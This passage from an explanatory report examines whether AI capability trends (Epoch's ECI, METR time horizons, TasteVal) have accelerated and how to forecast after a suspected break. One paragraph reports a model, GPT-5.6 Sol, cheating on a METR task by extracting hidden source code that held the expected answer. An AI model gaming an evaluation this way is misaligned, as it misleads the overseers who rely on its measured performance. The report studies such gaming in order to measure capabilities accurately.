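| Score with five tasks per level above level 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 18 | 23 | 28 |

The last row has a perfect kink after period 4. Both scores rank the models identically, so we can't tell from the ranking which scale is right. It also isn't obvious that the levels are equally far apart.

Some critics conclude that AI capability has no natural scale, so there may be no definite answer to whether it has accelerated. The spacing of ECI scores comes from the S-shaped function that Epoch assumes for every benchmark. Under this function, a rise from 50% to 73% on a given benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another function might fit the results about as well but space the models differently. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that separate the current leading models, so the benchmarks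 change as the models improve.

Whether a trend in time horizons appears to break can depend on the scale, even though time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to 12, was larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but in doublings it was little more than one of many similar steps.

One reply is that forecasters don't need a natural scale. To predict when horizons will reach a month, they need the trend in horizons, and a break in that trend matters for the forecast whatever it means for capability in general. This is a good defence of break tests, but it limits their conclusions to the measure being tested.

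Another reply is that researchers can investigate how a scale is distorted. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how human completion time translates into difficulty for AI models. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

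This correction would make the recent acceleration larger. On METR's newer suite, the frontier took almost two years to rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour, then nine months to pass five hours. Fithian finds that gains come easily in most of the first range but not in the second. However, the LessWrong reanalysis found little curvature in the same relationship, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

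Comparing developers can also help an analyst tell a distorted scale from a general change in the pace of research. A distorted scale bends every developer's series at the same score, while a change in pace bends them all at about the same date. Developers a year behind the frontier would be useful for this comparison, unless they also adopted the new methods a year late.

### When the measure itself changes

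METR has revised its measure several times, and the revisions affected old and new models differently. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though people had completed only five of these under timed conditions. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The measured increase in horizon from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore grew from 26-fold to 61-fold, although neither model had changed.

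| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure didn't change because METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept the old ones. The combined series therefore uses old measurements for the earliest models and new ones for later models. Progress since 2024 was 1.8 times the long-run pace on the old suite and is 2.2 times on the combined series, so the revision by itself strengthens the case for a break. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite. A safer test would use only models tested on the same version of the suite.

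METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. It ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old program. Switching to the new program changed the horizons by amounts ranging from a drop of a third for GPT-4o to a rise of a third for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same horizons with either program, so METR attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

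In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve it fits to each model's results. A penalty term had made the curves too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction amounts to about a month of progress. If only the newest model's horizon falls by 20%, the slope falls by about 4% for a two-year trend and 16% for a six-month trend.

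The horizon measure can behave oddly near the upper end of the task suite. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks, and when METR changed its results to successes on everything under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because perfect scores on short tasks allow a steeper curve, which falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. Errors in the task lengths also inflate the newest models' horizons most, because the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated. METR's rough correction reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% but makes little difference for models before Opus 4.5, so the uncorrected bias looks like a recent acceleration.

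Scoring rules can matter even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. The last column of the table is a new calculation comparing each result with the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, from February.

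| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time since Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No gain |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 8 weeks |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – | A month or less |

The same runs can therefore indicate a stall or an acceleration to several times the earlier pace. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, so it isn't a neutral choice. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. Using that judgement to choose a horizon for a break test would be circular, because the judgement relies partly on the trend being tested.

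### Agreement between measures

The ECI and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024, which makes a flaw in just one of the measures a less likely explanation. An error in METR's task lengths would not affect the results of the dozens of other benchmarks in the ECI, and a poor choice of benchmarks by Epoch would not affect METR's horizons. The agreement is weaker evidence against causes that the two measures share, such as the overlap in the models they cover.

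They also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, as does Epoch's mathematics index. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields natural targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If developers mainly improved performance on tasks they could check, all three measures would accelerate together while progress elsewhere continued at its old pace.

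Evidence from outside this group is more mixed. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, although it too consists of programming tasks, and only one of TasteVal's two metrics had a significant break. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the newest update from METR, extends METR's evaluations to longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where tasks required judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results on judgement concern the level of performance, so they don't show whether judgement has improved faster since 2024.

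Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data on real work inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's models could complete there with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is too short to establish a slope, and messy internal tasks may differ from METR's in ways other than difficulty. But such data don't depend on automatic scoring or on a benchmark designer's choice of tasks. A similar series starting well before 2024 would be a much stronger test of a general acceleration than another index built from coding and mathematics.

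## Forecasting after a suspected break

A forecaster who suspects a break has to decide how much of the old data to keep. If the trend really changed, keeping the old observations biases the forecast towards the earlier pace. Dropping them means estimating the slope from a few recent AI models, which makes it much less certain. Both problems add to the forecast error, so a slightly outdated trend estimated from many models can predict better than the current trend estimated from a few.

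### Why intervals from short windows widen quickly

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability, usually 95%. For a straight line fitted to n models, the variance of the prediction error at a future date t* is

s²[1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/Sxx]

where s² is the estimated error variance, t̄ is the mean release date, and Sxx is the sum of squared deviations of the release dates from that mean. The 1 represents the new model's own scatter around the trend, and 1/n the uncertainty about the level of the line. The last term represents the uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches. The interval extends on either side of the forecast by the square root of this variance times a critical value from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

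Dropping old models brings the mean date closer to the forecast date, which helps, but it shrinks Sxx much more. Sxx is 31.7 squared years for all 17 models in the frontier series and 1.1 for the eight released from September 2024 on. The table shows the effect on forecasts made from the last record in the data, Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The forecasts and intervals in this section are new calculations unless a source is named.

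| Years ahead | Last term, 8 models | 95% interval, 8 models | Last term, 17 models | 95% interval, 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | ±3.7 | 0.1 | ±9.1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | ±5.7 | 0.2 | ±9.6 |
| 2 | 5.7 | ±8.3 | 0.4 | ±10.3 |
| 3 | 11.2 | ±11.1 | 0.7 | ±11.2 |

After three years the two intervals are about equally wide, although the eight recent models scatter only a third as much around their line.

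### A forecast for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September 2026. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model gives it an ECI score of 167. The 17 frontier scores in Epoch AI's earlier table end more than nine months before the release, so a forecast based on them can be checked simply against the new score.

| Models in the fit | Points per year | Forecast | 95% interval | Error |
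|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, from September 2024 | 13.5 | 164.3 | 159.1 to 169.5 | 2.7 too low |
| All 17 | 10.9 | 159.5 | 150.0 to 168.9 | 7.5 too low |

The recent window's forecast was closer, but 167 is inside both intervals, so the result rules out neither line. It favours the recent line, because a score of 167 was about 3.6 times as likely under the eight-model forecast as under the 17-model forecast. That would turn even odds between the two into odds of 3.6 to 1 in its favour.

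A single result is even weaker evidence about whether the intervals have the right width. Intervals that contain only 80% of outcomes would still usually contain it. Rejecting a true coverage rate of 80% at the 5% level would take 14 independent results in a row inside their 95% intervals, and results from successive frontier models are not independent.

Changes between editions of the ECI also make the comparison less exact. The score of o1 rose from 142.3 to 142.7 in a later edition. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's table, while Jaffe and Sherburn use a later score of 153.5. If Astra's score is inflated by a similar amount, its equivalent on the old scale is closer to 165.5, which would reduce the error of both forecasts. A fair check would refit both lines to the old models' scores from the same edition as Astra's.

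### How large a break has to be

Once analysts have found a break, they usually fit the forecasting model only to the data after it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that including some data from before the break can make forecasts more accurate. They split the expected squared forecast error into a squared bias, which grows as the window reaches further back, and a variance, which usually falls. Old data are most useful when the break is small, when there are few observations after it, or when the errors became noisier at the break. If the errors became much less noisy, old data can increase the variance as well as the bias.

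The ECI shows how much the last condition matters. If the two separate lines on either side of September 2024 describe the true trend, a single line through all 17 models is biased by 4.8 points on 3 September 2026, the difference between the two forecasts. If the error variance were the same on both sides, the single line would give the better forecast on average as long as the true bias were less than 3.8 points. When the variances are allowed to differ, the variance before the break is about ten times as large as after it, and this threshold falls to 1.2 points, which makes the case for dropping the older scores much stronger.

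The estimated bias is uncertain, so comparing 4.8 with the break-even point is not enough. With equal variances, the break-even bias is one standard error of the difference between the two forecasts. A forecaster therefore needs evidence that the bias exceeds one standard error, not just that it differs from zero, as in an ordinary break test. If the break date is fixed in advance and the error variance is known, this raises the 5% critical value from 1.96 standard errors to 2.65. The difference for the ECI is only 1.3 standard errors with a pooled variance. With separate variances, it is 2.6 standard errors, which exceeds the critical value of about 2.3. The critical value is lower in this case because the break-even point is lower. This comparison does not account for a search over break dates.

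In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (2020), Boot and Pick developed a formal test of whether allowing for a break improves the forecast. The test remains close to optimal when the break is too small to date reliably. In a large set of macroeconomic series, they found that breaks relevant for forecasting were much rarer than existing tests suggest. In a summary, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), Pick says that a break has to be very large before modelling it makes the forecast more accurate. A significant Chow test is therefore not enough reason to discard the older models.

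### Choosing a window

A forecaster can try several starting points for the data instead of using either all of it or only the part after one estimated break. The next table does this for the ECI forecast for 3 September 2026.

| First model in the window | Models | Points per year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 17 | 10.9 | 159.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 10.4 | 158.6 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 12.7 | 162.4 |
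| Claude 3 Opus | 12 | 16.0 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 14.0 | 164.9 |
| o1-mini | 8 | 13.5 | 164.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 12.6 | 163.2 |

Leaving out only GPT-4 raises the forecast by almost five points. The forecast from the window starting at Claude 3 Opus came within 0.2 points of Astra's score, but nobody could have known this in November 2025. Choosing that window now because its forecast was accurate would repeat the mistake of picking a break date from the plot.

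Forecasters can also use cross-validation, which Epoch used to compare curves, to choose a window before the result is known. They predict the most recent observations from windows of different lengths and keep the length with the smallest average squared error. In their simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann set aside a quarter of the sample for this. A quarter of the 17 frontier models is about four, so one unusual release could determine which window is chosen. Pesaran and Timmermann also recommend that a window contain at least two to three times as many observations as the fitted trend has parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so it would need at least four to six models.

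Their alternative is to average the forecasts from all the windows, which requires no estimate of the break date. If each window must include at least six models, the ECI series has 12 possible windows, and their forecasts average 162.8. This average would be too low if the trend has changed and too high if it hasn't, but it avoids the largest errors.

Pesaran and Timmermann compared these methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. After a large break, estimating its date and using only the later data worked well. After a small break, the date estimates were poor, and averaging over windows often did better. If only the error variance had changed, using all the data was generally best. A method that used the break's estimated size and date to calculate how many earlier observations to keep usually did slightly worse than dropping them all, because both estimates were too noisy.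 Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting models on 60 macroeconomic series and found breaks in the vast majority, but no model was consistently best.

### METR's trend from three starting dates

The choice of window has a larger effect on METR's time horizons because they grow exponentially. The table extends the three doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* from the 320 minutes that it gives for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025:

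| Window | Doubling time | Early February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 7 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 8 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 9 hours | 93 hours |

After ten weeks the forecasts are still close together, but after a year the highest is almost five times the lowest. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, has a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes in METR's estimates, longer than all three trends predicted. These estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so this result doesn't show which window is right. By November all three forecasts exceed METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so measurements on the current tasks can't show which is right then either.

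These forecasts start from the measured horizon of a single model, so any error in that measurement carries over in full. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half as long as measured, all the forecasts would be twice as high as they should be. Starting from the fitted line would average out some of this error.

The figures also predate the March 2026 correction, which reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. That is well within the uncertainty of one measurement, but if the correction lowered the starting horizon by 20% and the slope since 2024 by 4%, the one-year forecast from that window would fall from 93 hours to about 66.

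### Intervals of the wrong width

A prediction interval depends on the error variance of future models. If the error variance changed at the break, a variance pooled from both sides is wrong for the period ahead. The eight recent ECI scores give an interval of 159.1 to 169.5 for September 2026. Pooling the variance of the early and late models widens it to 153.0 to 175.6, because pooling assumes that the next model could be as far from the trend as Gopher or GPT-3.5 was.

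The opposite error, an interval that is too narrow, is more dangerous because it makes a forecast look too precise. If the two variances had been reversed, so that the new ECI scores were noisier than the old ones, a nominal 95% interval using the pooled variance would contain the next score only about 84% of the time. METR's series may have this problem, since its newest time horizon estimates are the least certain.

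Using only the recent variance avoids both errors, but eight models are too few to estimate it precisely. The typical error in the recent ECI scores is 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 2.9. The t distribution allows for this uncertainty as long as future scores are as noisy as recent ones. They may not be, for example if new models have results on fewer benchmarks.

The standard formula also leaves out the uncertainty about the break date. For a kinked line through all 17 ECI scores, the forecast for 3 September 2026 depends on where the bend is:

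| Break date | Points per year after it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2023 | 13.5 | 163.6 |
| 1 January 2024 | 14.9 | 165.8 |
| 8 April 2024 (best fit) | 15.5 | 166.6 |
| 12 September 2024 | 16.8 | 167.9 |
| 1 January 2025 | 18.1 | 168.9 |

With the break fixed at the best-fitting date, the 95% forecast interval runs from 157.6 to 175.5. This is too narrow because it treats the date as known. The error is small here because dates that fit almost as well change the forecast by only two or three points, and the scatter of the early models already makes the interval wide.

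The break date matters more for the compute multiplier in TasteVal, the benchmark of AI-directed research. Jaffe and Sherburn give a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the multiplier's recent doubling time, or 2.3 to 4.8 months with the break date fixed. Over a year, the wider interval implies growth by a factor of 5 to 133, and the narrower one by a factor of 6 to 37, so fixing the date leaves out most of the upper range of the forecast.

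A bootstrap can produce a prediction interval that accounts for uncertainty about the break. In each bootstrap sample, the analyst searches for the break again, extends the resulting trend to the forecast date and adds a random error for the new model. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Even this interval doesn't account for another break before the forecast date, and Pesaran and Timmermann also assume there won't be one. One break in four years is too little evidence to estimate how often breaks occur, but at that rate, the chance of another break within a three-year forecast would be about even.

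### Giving old data less weight

Instead of keeping or dropping an observation, a forecaster can reduce its weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the weights that minimize the expected squared error. In the simplest case, a series fluctuates around a constant level that jumps once. Every observation after the jump should then get

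1 + mλ²

times the weight of every observation before it, where m is the number of earlier observations and λ is the size of the jump divided by the typical error. With nine earlier observations and a jump as large as the typical error, each recent observation counts ten times as much as each old one. Within each period the weights are equal, because the age of an observation doesn't matter if the level changed only once. If the level keeps drifting, the weights should fall steadily with age.

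Pesaran and colleagues calculated the benefit for a series of 100 observations with a break just before the last five. For a jump of half the typical error, the best weights reduced the expected squared error by 10% compared with equal weights, while using only the last five observations reduced it by 3%. For a jump of twice the typical error, both methods reduced it by 74%. Weighting therefore improves on discarding the earlier data mainly when the break is small, which is also when its size and date are hardest to estimate.

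When the break date is unknown, Pesaran and colleagues average the best weights over all possible dates, which gives weights that rise gradually towards the present. In long series, an error in the date affects the weights more than an error in the size of the break, so these robust weights don't require an estimate of the size.

These results don't transfer directly to benchmark trends, because they are for forecasts one step ahead and explanatory variables whose distribution stays the same, while release dates only increase. Applied to the 17 ECI scores, the robust weights give the last eight models 81% of the total weight. But the slope is only 11.9 points a year and the forecast for September 2026 is 161.9, much closer to the equal-weight forecast of 159.5 than one would expect from that 81%. The oldest models are so far from the mean date that they strongly influence the slope even with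 little weight, so the old data would need even less weight when forecasting a trend.

### Averaging over break and no break

A forecaster can also combine a model that has a break with one that doesn't, weighting each by its probability. The forecast then reflects the strength of the evidence for a break, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether that evidence crosses a threshold.

Epoch AI's Bayes factor of 5.7 for the kink would turn prior odds of 4 to 1 against a break into 5.7 to 4 in favour, a probability of about 59%. The kink predicts 166.6 for 3 September 2026 and the line 159.5, so the weighted forecast is

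0.59 × 166.6 + 0.41 × 159.5 = 163.7

The combined forecast's uncertainty has to include the disagreement between the models as well as the uncertainty within each. Each model's forecast has a standard error of a little over 4 points, and the combined forecast has one of about 5.5. A plan that depends on the pace of progress should probably use the two forecasts and their probabilities separately, because the combined forecast implies a pace that neither model predicts.

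New results change the weights on the kink and the line. Astra's score of 167 was about 4.3 times as likely under the kink as under the line, which would raise the probability of a break from 59% to 86%. If the equivalent score on the old scale were 165.5, the probability would be 79%. Both probabilities depend on the prior odds and assume that the errors are independent and equally variable. The comparison includes only the kink and the line, so a higher probability for the kink isn't evidence against a gradual acceleration.

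### TasteVal and the arrival of superintelligence

The choice between an old trend and a new one can move a long-range AI forecast by more than a year. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI could speed up AI research. One parameter is how quickly research taste improves as models become more capable. Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments and draw the right conclusions from results.

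The model allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of the AI research speed-up take less time than the one before. Better taste speeds up research, which produces AI models with better taste. Whether the singularity happens depends heavily on how much taste improves with each gain in capability.

On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since the break. Jaffe and Sherburn substituted this rate into the parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, used in August 2026, which imply a doubling about every 8 points. They ran 10,000 simulations:

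| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The extrapolations assume that the recent rate continues, that it also applies to research at leading AI companies, and that the unmeasured parts of research taste improve equally fast. TasteVal gives models a fixed problem, so it doesn't test whether they can choose one worth solving. Its tasks run on a single graphics processor and can be scored quickly and reliably, unlike much frontier research. On four tasks where the models could not see the scoring rule, two models' compute multipliers fell by half or more, but with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant.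 Both fell by a similar proportion, so the result gave no evidence that the growth rate is different when the scoring rule is hidden.

The improvement may also slow or reach a limit that the recent trend doesn't show, if further gains require fundamentally new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final solutions by originality, and none contained a fundamentally new component. Other biases could make the estimate too low. AI companies may not yet train models specifically for research taste, and the benchmark measures gains when experiments run one after another, whereas companies run many at once.

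The choice of window matters here as much as it does for the ECI. Before the break, the compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points, about half as fast as Kokotajlo's parameters imply (about 8 points per doubling). The recent rate is almost twice as fast as they imply, so the old and new trends would move his forecast in opposite directions. But the 95% interval for the recent rate, 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, includes his value, so TasteVal supports a faster rate than his but doesn't rule his out.

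A second calculation is similarly sensitive. In an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, AI research can keep accelerating on its own if capability gains increase research output enough. Jaffe and Sherburn found that TasteVal's recent rate would meet this condition for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided that AI directs all the experiments and no research spending goes to people. If a third of the spending went to human researchers, only the upper half of those values would suffice, and none would once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.
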